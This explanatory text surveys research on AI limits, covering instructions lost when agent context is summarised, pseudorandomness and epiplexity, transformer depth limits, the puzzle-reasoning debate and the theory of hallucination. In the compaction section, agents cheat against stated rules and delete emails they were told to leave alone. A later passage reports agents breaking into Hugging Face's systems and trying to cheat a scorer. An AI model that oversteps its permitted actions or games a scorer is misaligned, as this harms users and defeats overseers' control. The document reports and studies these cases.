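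A model can also lose instructions without its success rate falling. The program-rebuilding tasks in Salle and colleagues' study came with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the software prompted the model to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. In real programming sessions, summaries lost 6.2% of instructions about what to build but 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest this happens because models write down what they need to continue the task, and they can continue without the rules.

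In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before its context was summarized. Afterwards, a message such as "continue" led it to delete emails in 30 of the 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

In the wider tests, 17% of such instructions survived, compared with 81% in the real programming sessions. Most of the summarizers in the wider tests were open models, and the researchers inserted each instruction once into about 100,000 tokens of other material. The 17% is therefore a poor guide to how often the strongest models lose instructions in ordinary use.

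### Finding a false picture in the record

A summary can also add things that never happened or that nobody asked for. In one of Min and Chen's examples, a user asked an agent to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into an instruction to send the movie list, and the agent sent every title, including ones the friend had not requested. After the summary, the agent could not tell the summarizer's plan from an established fact.

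In the summaries Min and Chen studied, 67.7% of open to-do items had no source in the apps' outputs or the previous summary, compared with 3.4% of exact identifiers such as names and numbers. Not all of these to-do items were errors, since a plan can be sensible without such a source. But when Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused each failure, they found that 29 of those actions carried out a specific summary entry. Of these 29 entries, 22 had no support in the apps' outputs and another three contradicted them.

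Omissions and distortions in a summary tend to leave different signs in an agent's log. Among the failed runs that Chen and colleagues examined, agents repeated finished work 18.2 percentage points more often when the summary had left out something critical. Summaries that presented a guess as settled appeared in 56.7% of runs that ended too early and 46.0% of runs that used up their actions. An evaluator who sees repeated searches or a sudden unsupported conclusion should compare the last summary with the history it replaced. This is possible only if the software saved that history outside the agent's context.

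A rule missing from the summary does not prove that compaction caused a violation. In Salle and colleagues' runs, cheating began before the first summary. Restoring a lost rule also may not fully correct the agent. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' controlled tests, storing instructions separately and adding them to each summary preserved more than 90% of them. But in the email experiment, when they repeated the instruction not to act, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In at least one session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

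## Working out what limited computation can extract from data

A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a small random number, the seed, into a long string of bits that look like coin flips. Anyone with the seed can reproduce the whole string, but an observer without it can do little better than guess. That observer can be in much the same position as someone betting on a remote digit of π, who lacks only the calculation needed to know it.

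### Randomness that depends on the observer

Suppose a generator turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits. The seed determines every bit, so the string has only 128 bits of entropy. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed until one reproduced the start of the string, and then predict the rest perfectly. But there are 2¹²⁸ seeds, and a computer testing a billion billion of them per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

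Cryptographers define the property by what an efficient test can detect. A generator $G$ that stretches $k$ bits into $n$ bits is pseudorandom if every efficient test $D$ satisfies

$$\left|\Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] - \Pr[D(u) = 1]\right| < \text{negl}(k)$$

where $s$ is a random seed, $u$ is a string of $n$ truly random bits, and $\text{negl}(k)$ shrinks faster than one over any power of $k$. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of $k$. An equivalent definition says that no efficient program can predict the next bit noticeably better than chance.

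Nobody has proved that such generators exist. They exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Modern cryptography also assumes that one-way functions exist. In practice, the numerical library JAX makes random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *From Entropy to Epiplexity*).

A neural network trained on billions of these bits should end up giving each next bit a 50% chance of being 1. No efficient learner can do better, so this uncertainty is justified. The system with the kitchen camera described earlier was uncertain because the picture didn't contain the answer, whereas this network has the answer in its data but would need the seed or enough computation to work it out.

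### How computation creates usable information

Entropy and the rest of Shannon's theory ignore computing power, so they can't express this difference. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, instead start from a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction methods that the observer is able to use. The predictive V-information that $X$ gives about $Y$ is the amount by which seeing $X$ improves the best prediction from that set:

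$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Each $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the lowest average surprise any method in $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve, without $X$ in the first term and with it in the second. Surprise is the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability the method gave to the actual outcome, so an outcome given a 50% chance has a surprise of 1 bit. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible method, the formula gives Shannon's mutual information.

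Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and $Y$ is whether they match. An observer who can only add up evidence from each coin separately learns nothing about $Y$, because either coin alone leaves a 50% chance of a match, so the V-information is 0 bits. If a program first compares the coins and passes on "same" or "different", the V-information for the same observer is 1 bit.

Xu and colleagues' main example is an intercepted message in which an opponent describes their plans. Suppose the opponent is equally likely to be planning an attack or a retreat, and the message is encrypted in a way that unlimited computation could break. The encrypted message carries 1 bit of Shannon information about the plan, as much as the original text. But someone who can read and can't break codes gets almost no usable information from it. Decrypting the message raises the V-information for that reader from about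 0 bits to 1.

Shannon's data processing inequality states that no processing of $X$ can make it more informative about $Y$. This suits a communication line, where the receiver can't recover what the line has lost, but it doesn't explain why most of machine learning is useful. A network that turns pixels into features adds no Shannon information about what a picture shows, yet a simple classifier can classify the picture far more accurately from the features than from the pixels.

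V-information also depends on direction. If $h$ is a one-way function, $X$ provides almost all the information about $h(X)$, but $h(X)$ provides almost no usable information about $X$. V-information is also easier to estimate than Shannon information. If the methods in $\mathcal{V}$ are simple enough, the estimation error typically shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples, whereas estimates of Shannon information are known to be unreliable for complex data such as images.

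Finzi and colleagues see two gaps in the measure. It can limit how long a prediction takes but not how long it takes to find the prediction method, so the best method in $\mathcal{V}$ may be one that no feasible training run would find. It also measures only how predictable something is, so it may not distinguish a model that perfectly predicts a repetitive text from one that perfectly predicts a detailed text, although the second has learned much more.

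### Separating structure from noise

Epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, is meant to measure what the second model has learned. Finzi and colleagues consider all programs $P$ that can assign probabilities to the data, and generate samples like it, within a time limit $T$. From these they take the program that gives the shortest total description:

$$P^{*} = \arg\min_{P} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

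The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average surprise of the data under the program's predictions. For the program that minimizes their sum, the first term is the epiplexity of the data and the second is its time-bounded entropy.

In a made-up example, three programs model the same collection of texts. The first captures only letter frequencies. It is 2,000 bits long and encodes the texts in another 800,000 bits, for a total of 802,000. The second also captures some grammar. It is 60,000 bits long and encodes the texts in 600,000, for a total of 660,000. The third captures still more. It is 90,000 bits long and encodes the texts in 500,000, for a total of 590,000, but it runs too slowly for the time limit. The second program therefore has the smallest total within the limit, so epiplexity is its length, 60,000 bits, and time-bounded entropy is the other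 600,000. If the limit rises enough to admit the third program, epiplexity increases to 90,000 bits and time-bounded entropy falls to 500,000, although the texts are the same.

For the generator with a 128-bit seed, a program that tries every seed might be 2,000 bits long and leave 128 bits of surprise, but it could never finish in time. The best feasible program treats all million-bit strings as equally likely. It might be 100 bits long, and it leaves a million bits of surprise. To a bounded observer, the output is therefore nearly all noise, with almost no structure to learn. Finzi and colleagues prove that this is true of pseudorandom generators in general.

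They prove much less about data with a lot of structure. Their theorem, which also assumes that one-way functions exist, shows that some data sources have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. Measurements suggest that the epiplexity of natural data grows far faster than this.

### Estimating structure from a loss curve

Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks. A network's loss is its average surprise at data it hasn't yet been trained on, and it falls as the network learns. The simpler of their two estimates adds up how far the loss at each step is above the final loss:

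$$|P| \approx \sum_{i=0}^{M-1} \left( \log_2 \frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)} \right)$$

Here $Z_i$ is the example at step $i$, $P_i$ is the network before training on it, and $P_M$ is the finished network. The sum is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the curve's final value.

Suppose the loss starts at 10 bits per token, falls steadily to 4 over the first million tokens, and then stays there. The area between the loss curve and its final level is a triangle of 3 million bits. If the data is one phrase repeated over and over, the loss might drop from 10 to zero within 1,000 tokens, for an area of only 5,000 bits. On pseudorandom data the loss never falls, so the area is zero. A low estimate can therefore mean either that the data is trivial, in which case the final loss is near zero, or that the model can't learn its structure, in which case the final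 loss stays high.

This estimate is convenient because most training runs already record the curve, but it is not a strict bound. The stricter method trains a second network on text generated by the first and adds up the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions at every step. It takes two to ten times as long and usually gives an estimate several times smaller. The two methods ranked datasets similarly in Finzi and colleagues' tests, so the estimates are more trustworthy for comparing datasets than for measuring absolute amounts. Both methods assume that a transformer trained in the usual way comes close to the best program for the time limit.

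Finzi and colleagues used the stricter method with a limit of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, and found the most structure in web text, less in chess games and the least in small photographs. Over 99% of the information in the photographs was noise, such as the exact shade of each pixel. Combining the theory with published figures on how language models improve with size and data suggests that each tenfold increase in computation extracts about 55% more structure from text, until the size of the dataset becomes the limit.

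### Three paradoxes about information

Finzi and colleagues designed epiplexity to resolve three conflicts between information theory and machine learning in practice. The first is that a fixed procedure seems unable to create information. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learned superhuman chess from the rules alone. Because the rules and the training program are short, the result contains almost no information under classical theory, yet the trained network holds megabytes of strategy.

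To study this on a small scale, the team used cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change in steps. A rule sets each cell's next colour based on its current colour and those of its two neighbours, and there are 256 such rules. The team trained language models to predict, from a random row of 64 cells, the row 48 steps later, using 100 million tokens of examples for each of three rules.

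| Rule | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Levels off quickly | Low | Low |
| 30 | Makes no progress | Highest | Almost none |
| 54 | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's colour, so 48 steps just shift the row 48 places to the right. Rule 30 scrambles the row so much that the models can't predict the result. Rule 54 produces shapes that travel and collide, which a model can learn to recognize. All three rules are equally short to write down, so the differences come entirely from what the models could work out.

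The second paradox is that the order in which a bounded observer learns things can matter a great deal, although in Shannon's theory learning $X$ and then $Y$ gives exactly as much information as learning $Y$ and then $X$. For example, it is easy to multiply 89 by 97 but harder to find which two primes give 8,633. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, no known method can recover them from their product in practice on an ordinary computer. Finzi and colleagues saw the same asymmetry with eight steps of rule 30. A transformer learned to predict the later row from the earlier one perfectly, but always fell short of the theoretical best when predicting the earlier row from the later one.

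In one experiment, transformers were trained on Lichess chess games written in two ways. In one version, the moves came before the final position, so the model could work out the position by following the moves. In the other, the position came first, and the model had to infer how the game had reached it. Putting the position first made the data harder to predict and increased its epiplexity. With little computation, the difference disappeared, probably because the models had learned only surface patterns that both versions share.

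The third paradox is that a model trained to predict data can apparently learn more than the process that produced it, even though that process seems to be all there is to learn. A novelist can choose the murderer first and write the clues afterwards, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to reason from the clues. Finzi and colleagues built a version of this by running rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hiding the first $h$ cells of the starting row. The loss fell to $h$ bits, as it should when $2^h$ starting rows are possible, but the computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with $h$. The model had apparently learned to test candidate rows against the visible result and rule them out, which the program that made the data never does.

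In an easier version, each sequence of 512 symbols followed a random table of probabilities for which of eight symbols comes next. The model received part of the table and had to infer the rest from the sequence. Epiplexity was highest when the table was partly hidden, because the model had to learn both to use the visible part and to infer the hidden part.

### Why more structure may not help on a new task

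A model may be able to reuse structure that it learned from one kind of data on another. Finzi and colleagues trained the chess models further on two new, closely related tasks. The position-first model, which had learned more structure, was clearly better at judging who was winning, but the two models did about equally well at finding the best move in chess puzzles.

Finzi and colleagues state that high epiplexity does not guarantee good performance on any particular task. The measure counts bits of structure regardless of what the structure is about. A model that has learned a lot about chess openings may have a high score without having learned any medicine.

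Such a score can be a poor guide to how useful features are. *Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026), a preprint from the company Kubo Technologies, studies an easily computed stand-in for epiplexity that engineers can use as a training goal. It proves that two sets of features can have identical scores even though one allows perfect classification and the other allows only chance accuracy. In an experiment with image models trained on different goals, a simple observer's error in predicting the features fell by 84% for one model and 19% for another, yet the second model's features gave higher accuracy on the standard ImageNet test (7.0% against 3.3%). All the accuracies were very low after short training runs, and the results concern only the stand-in. They are a reason for caution about using such scores as training goals, but not evidence against epiplexity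 itself.

### How much a model can compute in one pass

An ordinary program could solve the rule 30 task that the language models failed. Updating 64 cells 48 times takes 3,072 simple operations, which a phone can do in far less than a second. The models had to produce the final row without writing down the rows in between, and a transformer can do only a limited number of sequential operations before each token.

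A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can do many operations at once, but an operation that needs the result of another has to wait for a later layer. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that if the precision of a transformer's numbers grows only logarithmically with input length, everything it can compute in one pass is in the complexity class TC⁰. This class contains the problems that can be solved by constant-depth circuits whose number of gates grows at most polynomially with input length. The gates can take any number of inputs, and some check whether most of their inputs are on.

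Such circuits probably can't work out the final order of five cups after a long list of instructions for rearranging them. Suppose the cups are numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, and each instruction either swaps the first two cups or moves the first cup to the end. Swapping and then moving gives the order 1, 3, 4, 5, 2. Moving and then swapping gives 3, 2, 4, 5, 1. The order of the instructions matters, so the solver can't just count how often each one occurs.

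Someone following a thousand instructions for rearranging five objects only has to remember the current arrangement, which is one of 120 and takes 6.9 bits. The difficulty is doing the work in parallel. A circuit can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs and repeat this with the results, which takes 10 rounds for 1,024 instructions and one more each time the number doubles. A constant-depth circuit has a fixed number of rounds, however many instructions there are. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that if such circuits could do this for five objects, they could solve every problem in a larger class called NC¹. Most computer scientists believe that they can't, but nobody has proved it. With four objects or fewer, constant depth is enough.

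The theorem doesn't determine the length at which a particular model fails. If each layer did one round perfectly, 30 layers could handle about a billion instructions, but trained networks do much worse. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) found that transformers needed more layers as sequences of such rearrangements got longer, even when the sequences had only a few dozen instructions or fewer. A recurrent network with one layer could follow them step by step. Common state-space models had the same weakness as transformers, even though they carry a state from one token to the next.

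Predicting the result of a long process does not always take many steps. In rule 102, another cellular automaton, each cell switches colour if its right neighbour is black. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) shows that after 1,024 steps, a cell's colour depends on only two cells of the starting row, because all the other influences cancel out. Simulating the process takes 524,800 cell updates, but a single comparison of those two cells gives the same answer. A model that fails on a long problem may therefore have too few computation steps, or it may not have learned the shortcut.

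Writing down intermediate steps lets a transformer overcome its depth limit. If it writes the arrangement of the cups after each instruction, it can produce each new token with an easy lookup from the last arrangement and the next instruction, so the text acts as extra layers. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) proved that a number of steps proportional to the input's length is enough for the cup problem. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. If it grows only logarithmically, the class of solvable problems expands slightly at most.

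These theorems show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. In Finzi and colleagues' last experiment with rule 54, one type of model predicted the final row directly and another generated the rows in between. With little computation, the direct model gave the better overall description, probably by learning how the moving shapes travel and collide. Above a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step model suddenly became better, and epiplexity dropped because the rule is short.

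Written steps also don't always reflect how a model reached its answer, though Sunehag notes that they can improve performance even when they don't.

### The dispute over puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested whether long written reasoning lets models solve increasingly hard puzzles. They used four puzzles with adjustable difficulty, including the Tower of Hanoi. In that puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves.

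Models that reason at length did no better than ordinary models on the easiest puzzles, but clearly better on moderately hard ones. Both kinds scored zero on the hardest puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, they had reached zero by 10 disks. As puzzles approached the difficulty at which accuracy fell to zero, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure made little difference.

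Within days, Lawsen (2025) published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits Anthropic's Claude Opus as an author. It argued that the results reflected limits on output, not on reasoning. Solving the puzzle with fifteen disks takes 32,767 moves. At about 10 tokens per move, the list would take over 300,000 tokens, but the models had about 64,000. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves, the models could write one. Some versions of another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, had no solution, but the test counted every answer to them as a failure.

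The objection about the river puzzle is decisive for the impossible versions, but the output limit can't explain all the failures. A ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, which is well within the limit. Asking for a program instead tests whether the model knows the procedure, while a computer does the work of following it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) repeated both puzzles. Models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when given only solvable versions, but they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could answer a few moves at a time.

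A small error rate can explain much of such a collapse. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right has a 36% chance of completing 1,023 moves without a mistake and practically no chance of completing 32,767. To solve the 15-disk puzzle half the time, it would need to make fewer than one error in 47,000 moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by splitting up the work. Each call to a small model made one move, following a procedure in its instructions, and the system took a vote among several calls before going on. It solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The limit in the Apple study therefore applied to single models working through a long list of moves unchecked, not to every system built from them.

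By 2026, AI systems were doing far longer computations on much harder problems. Sunehag describes a proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026 about the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern fluid flow. Roughly 10,000 agents wrote about 130 billion tokens over 88 hours, or about 13 million each. This result rules out the interpretation that written reasoning stops being useful after a few thousand steps, though it doesn't repeat the Apple test or show how often such runs fail.

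### Knowledge within a budget of work

If a system needs 130 billion tokens to reach a result, it is unclear whether it knew the answer beforehand. Sunehag, of Google DeepMind, defines knowledge relative to a budget. A system knows how to do a task to a given standard if it can do so with at most $b$ units of work and $\lambda$ symbols of help. Sunehag calls the standards a system can reach at each budget its *grasp*, and success through a large amount of work *grind*.

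In one of Sunehag's examples, a system searches for a secret string of $n$ bits by testing one candidate at a time. If it is given the first $\lambda$ bits as a hint, it needs $2^{n-\lambda}$ tests in the worst case. A 20-bit string takes 1,048,576 tests without a hint and 1,024 with a 10-bit hint, and each further bit of the hint halves the number. A question can therefore seem beyond a system's knowledge with one computation budget and trivial with another, and a small hint in the wording can have the same effect as a thousand times more computation.

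Sunehag applies the same idea to models that sometimes succeed by luck. A model that solves a task in 10% of attempts needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of solving it at least once, while a model that solves it in 40% of attempts needs 5. A score that allows many attempts can make the two models look alike. Someone who says that a model knows something should therefore state how many tokens and attempts it had, and whether the claim covers the weights alone or also the software that checks and retries answers.

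Theoretical models of an ideal agent usually ignore how much computation the agent needs. AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect learner, considers every environment that a program could simulate and chooses the best action without counting its own computation. Sunehag's work-bounded agents count everything they do as work, including reading observations, updating beliefs and deciding what to compute. They can save work by storing useful results, as a chess program does with a table of solved endgames. Whether such a table is worth building depends on how often the agent will use it (see "Choosing which limit to relax" for the calculation).

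More work can't make an impossible task solvable, but it may still produce a passing score. Sunehag points to the OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a security evaluation in July 2026. According to the investigators, the agents that began looking for ways to cheat the scorer were usually ones that had accidentally received impossible tasks.

### Evidence that is too hard to interpret

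Some questions can't be answered with any realistic amount of computation, even when a system knows exactly how its evidence was produced. The robot in the corridor could update its beliefs because it had a table of how likely each observation was from each square. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, studies a decision maker who instead has a full description of the process that produces the evidence and must work out the probabilities from it. For example, an investor may understand a company's accounting and auditing procedures without knowing how often they would produce a report like its latest one if the company were failing.

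Liu fixes the possible states, the actions and their payoffs, and looks for an efficient method that always picks the action with the highest expected payoff. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, such a method exists only if one action is best in every state, in which case the evidence doesn't matter. This holds even with only two possible signals.

The right choice can depend on a very small difference. Suppose the process uses 100 random bits, and investing is the better choice only if more than half of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations lead to a certain result. A million simulated runs would estimate that share to within about 0.1 percentage points. But the true share may exceed half by a single combination, and no known method can detect that without an infeasible amount of counting.

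Finding a good choice can be computationally hard, even if it need not be the best one. Suppose investing pays 10 if the company is sound and 1 if it is not, while cash pays 5 either way. An investor who always holds cash gets at least 50% of the best expected payoff after any report. According to Liu's theorem, no efficient method can guarantee even 51% after every report unless P equals NP, which few computer scientists believe.

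Simulation can fail if the investor must choose well after every possible report, because a report that completely settles whether the company is sound may be so rare that no simulation ever produces it. Simulation works if the investor only needs to do well on average and the report can take a manageable number of forms. The investor runs the process many times for each state, counts how often each form appears, and chooses accordingly. With enough runs, the investor's average result can be as close to the best possible as desired, with any level of confidence short of certainty. If the number of possible forms is astronomically large, as it is for free text, even a good average is impossible to achieve in the worst case.

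Liu's results concern the hardest processes anyone could describe, but real companies and medical tests may be much easier to interpret. A learned system can do well on them by recognizing familiar kinds of evidence. This is least likely to work on a rare report, because the system has seen few or none like it and can't derive its meaning in the time available.

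## Predicting where limits produce confident errors

A system that lacks information, memory or time can report low confidence or decline to answer. Language models often state something false instead. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for a plausible but false statement that a language model presents as fact.

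### From judging statements to generating them

Kalai and colleagues explain these errors by comparing the task of generating statements with the task of judging whether statements are valid. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of true statements, sampled from the same source as the training data, and false ones, picked at random from all plausible falsehoods. A language model can take this test by labelling a statement valid whenever it gives that statement a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of plausible falsehoods. The share of falsehoods in the model's own output, err, then satisfies

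$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is the share of the test that the model gets wrong, and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the difference between how much of the model's output lies above the cutoff and how much of the training source does.

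The proof depends on where the model puts its probability. If a falsehood passes the test, the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and so generates it at least that often. If true statements fail the test, the model has given them too little probability, and a calibrated model must have put the missing probability on other statements below the cutoff. The valid statements below the cutoff can have a total probability of at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the remainder goes to falsehoods.

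Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability. Since 1/365 is below the cutoff of 1/364, the model labels every date false and gets half the test wrong. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 99.7% for its guesses, which agrees with the 99.7% error rate of picking one of 365 dates at random.

The formula also applies when a model is too simple for its task. A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, so it has to finish "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way. If both are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time.

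The model in the birthday example gives each date a probability of 0.3%, and anyone who asked repeatedly would get different answers, as happened with DeepSeek-V3. But each answer states one date without qualification, so a user who reads only one answer sees no sign of the uncertainty in the model's probabilities.

### The share of facts seen once

The next step is to estimate how often users will ask about facts missing from the training data. Suppose the data mentions birthdays 1,000 times, with ten mentions each for 80 famous people and one each for 200 others. A mention removed at random has a 20% chance of being the only one for that person, in which case the remaining data doesn't contain that birthday. If users' questions follow the same distribution as the mentions, a new question is like the removed mention, so about 20% of questions will concern birthdays the model has never seen.

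This estimate goes back to Alan Turing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the *Nature* version of the research, defines it as the fraction of training samples that occur exactly once. In the example, 200 of the 280 people appear only once, but the fraction is 200 of 1,000 because each mention counts as a sample.

Kalai and colleagues prove that with a probability of at least 99%,

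$$\text{err} \ge s - \delta - \frac{2}{w} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $s$ is the share of facts seen once, $w$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and $N$ is the number of training examples. They summarize this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. The exact guarantee is weaker on small datasets. For a perfectly calibrated model, it is 7.7% with a million examples and 18% with 100 million.

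The theorem assumes that the training data contains no errors, that each answer is random and independent of the others, and that the model is calibrated. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text, tends to produce calibration in the sense the theorem requires, because if the statements above the cutoff had too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities down or up would reduce the model's loss. Later training can undo this calibration. On multiple-choice questions, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

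Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner whose error rate is almost as low as the theorem allows. It remembers everything it has seen, including facts it saw only once, and makes errors only on facts it hasn't seen. Real models do worse because they often fail to learn a fact from a single mention.

### Why new statements include false ones

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that even if calibration leads to hallucination, developers can't avoid hallucination just by giving up calibration. They use Kalai and Vempala's 2024 framework, in which the model generates statements without a prompt. The framework assumes that everything in the training data is true, that true statements are rare among all possible ones, and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

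Das and Srivastava define innovation as the probability that the model produces a statement outside its training data. Because all the training data is true, any model that hallucinates must also be innovating. A model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, because it has no way to distinguish true unseen statements from false ones. Suppose one unseen statement in a million is true, and a model devotes 10% of its output to unseen statements. On average, one ten-millionth of its output is both new and true, and there is at least a 99% chance that at least 99.99% of its new output is false.

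Calibration matters because it forces a model to innovate when its training data leaves out much of the source. An uncalibrated model that innovates for some other reason can also hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala's original bound weakened as the training data grew, unless they also assumed that unseen statements had equal expected probabilities. Without that assumption, enough data might still have eliminated hallucination. Das and Srivastava rule this out for any model that keeps innovating, and they don't need the assumption.

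The conclusion depends largely on the assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. A model that has learned arithmetic can correctly answer a sum it has never seen, so it can make new statements without hallucinating. The framework also counts a statement as true only if the source of the training data could produce it, so a correct statement that appears nowhere in Wikipedia would count as a hallucination for a model trained on Wikipedia. The result therefore predicts invented birthdays better than it predicts errors in conclusions that a model can work out.

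### Why a full memory accepts falsehoods

More training data can reduce the number of unseen facts, but the model still has to store what it sees. Guo and Li (2026) isolate this storage problem in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*. In their setup, the model sees every fact during training, the data has no errors, and any claim the model has not seen counts as false. Only a shortage of memory can then stop the model from accepting every fact and rejecting all other claims.

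Suppose $n$ facts are chosen at random from a vast number of claims, and the model has $b$ bits of memory per fact. It must accept every fact and wants to accept as few other claims as possible. Its $nb$ bits allow $2^{nb}$ settings, each of which accepts a particular set of claims. If that set is a fraction $q$ of all claims, it contains all $n$ facts with a probability of about $q^n$. The settings can cover every possible list of facts only if $2^{nb} q^n$ is at least 1, so

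$$q \ge 2^{-b}$$

With 2 bits per fact, the model accepts at least 25% of false claims. With 10 bits, the minimum is 0.098%.

A learner can approach this minimum with the random answer sheets described earlier. Each sheet marks a random fraction $q$ of all claims as true, and the learner stores the number of the first sheet that marks all $n$ facts. It searches about $q^{-n}$ sheets to find one, so the number takes about $n \log_2(1/q)$ bits, or $b$ bits per fact. The sheet also marks some false claims as true by chance, and nothing on it distinguishes them from the facts.

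A language model can also give a claim a probability, which might seem to allow it to express doubt. Guo and Li consider a model that scores each claim between 0 and 1 and pays the usual training penalty, log-loss. A fact with score $x$ costs $-\ln x$, and a false claim costs $-\ln(1-x)$. Let $\varepsilon_K$ be the average penalty on facts and $\varepsilon_N$ the average penalty on false claims. The scores that achieve these penalties with the least memory are unique. Every fact gets the same score $x^*$, a fraction $q^*$ of false claims also gets $x^*$, and all other false claims get zero, where

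$$x^* = e^{-\varepsilon_K}, \qquad q^* = \frac{\varepsilon_N}{-\ln(1-x^*)}, \qquad b = \log_2 \frac{1}{q^*}$$

Guo and Li derive this from a more general theorem, which states that the memory needed per fact is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the scores of facts and the scores of false claims. They then find the best scores with variational calculus, but a shorter argument also works. Write $c(x)$ for the penalty $-\ln(1-x)$. Because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, the divergence satisfies

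$$b \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{facts}}\left[\log_2 c(x)\right] - \log_2 \varepsilon_N$$

For a given average penalty on facts, the first term on the right is smallest when all facts have the same score, because $\log_2 c(x)$ is a convex function of $-\ln x$. This gives the formula for $q^*$. The remaining false claims get a score of zero because a nonzero score that no fact has would add to the penalty without saving memory.

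The shared score can be high or low, depending on how much weight training gives to facts and to false claims. With equal weight, the best shared score is $1/(1+q)$, which is 80% with 2 bits per fact and 99.9% with 10 bits.

These scores can badly mislead someone who asks about a different mix of claims. Suppose 1,000 of 10 million claims are facts. With 10 bits per fact, the model gives 99.9% confidence to every fact and to about 9,800 false claims. (The formula assumes that facts are a vanishingly small share of all claims, so the count of false claims is about 5% too high.) If a user picks claims at random, only about 9% of those with a score of 99.9% are true.

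### Why no threshold removes them

Raising the threshold for accepting a claim does not help in this example, because any threshold up to 99.9% accepts all 9,800 false claims and any higher threshold rejects every fact.

Better calibration would not solve the problem either. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves that if scores are calibrated for the claims users ask about, at least 90% of the claims scored at 90% or more are true. But a calibrated model with the same memory would score each fact and each of the 9,800 false claims at about 9%, so a user who accepts only claims scored at 90% or more would accept none of them.

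A model can do better if training allows it to forget some facts. Let $\alpha$ be its recall, the share of facts it accepts, and let $\beta$ be the share of false claims it accepts. Guo and Li show that the minimum memory per fact is

$$b = \alpha \log_2 \frac{\alpha}{\beta} + (1-\alpha) \log_2 \frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta}$$

The table gives the lowest possible share of false claims accepted when the number of claims is very large.

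| Recall | 2 bits per fact | 5 bits per fact | 10 bits per fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 3.1% | 0.098% |
| 90% | 15.2% | 1.5% | 0.032% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.024% | 0.000024% |

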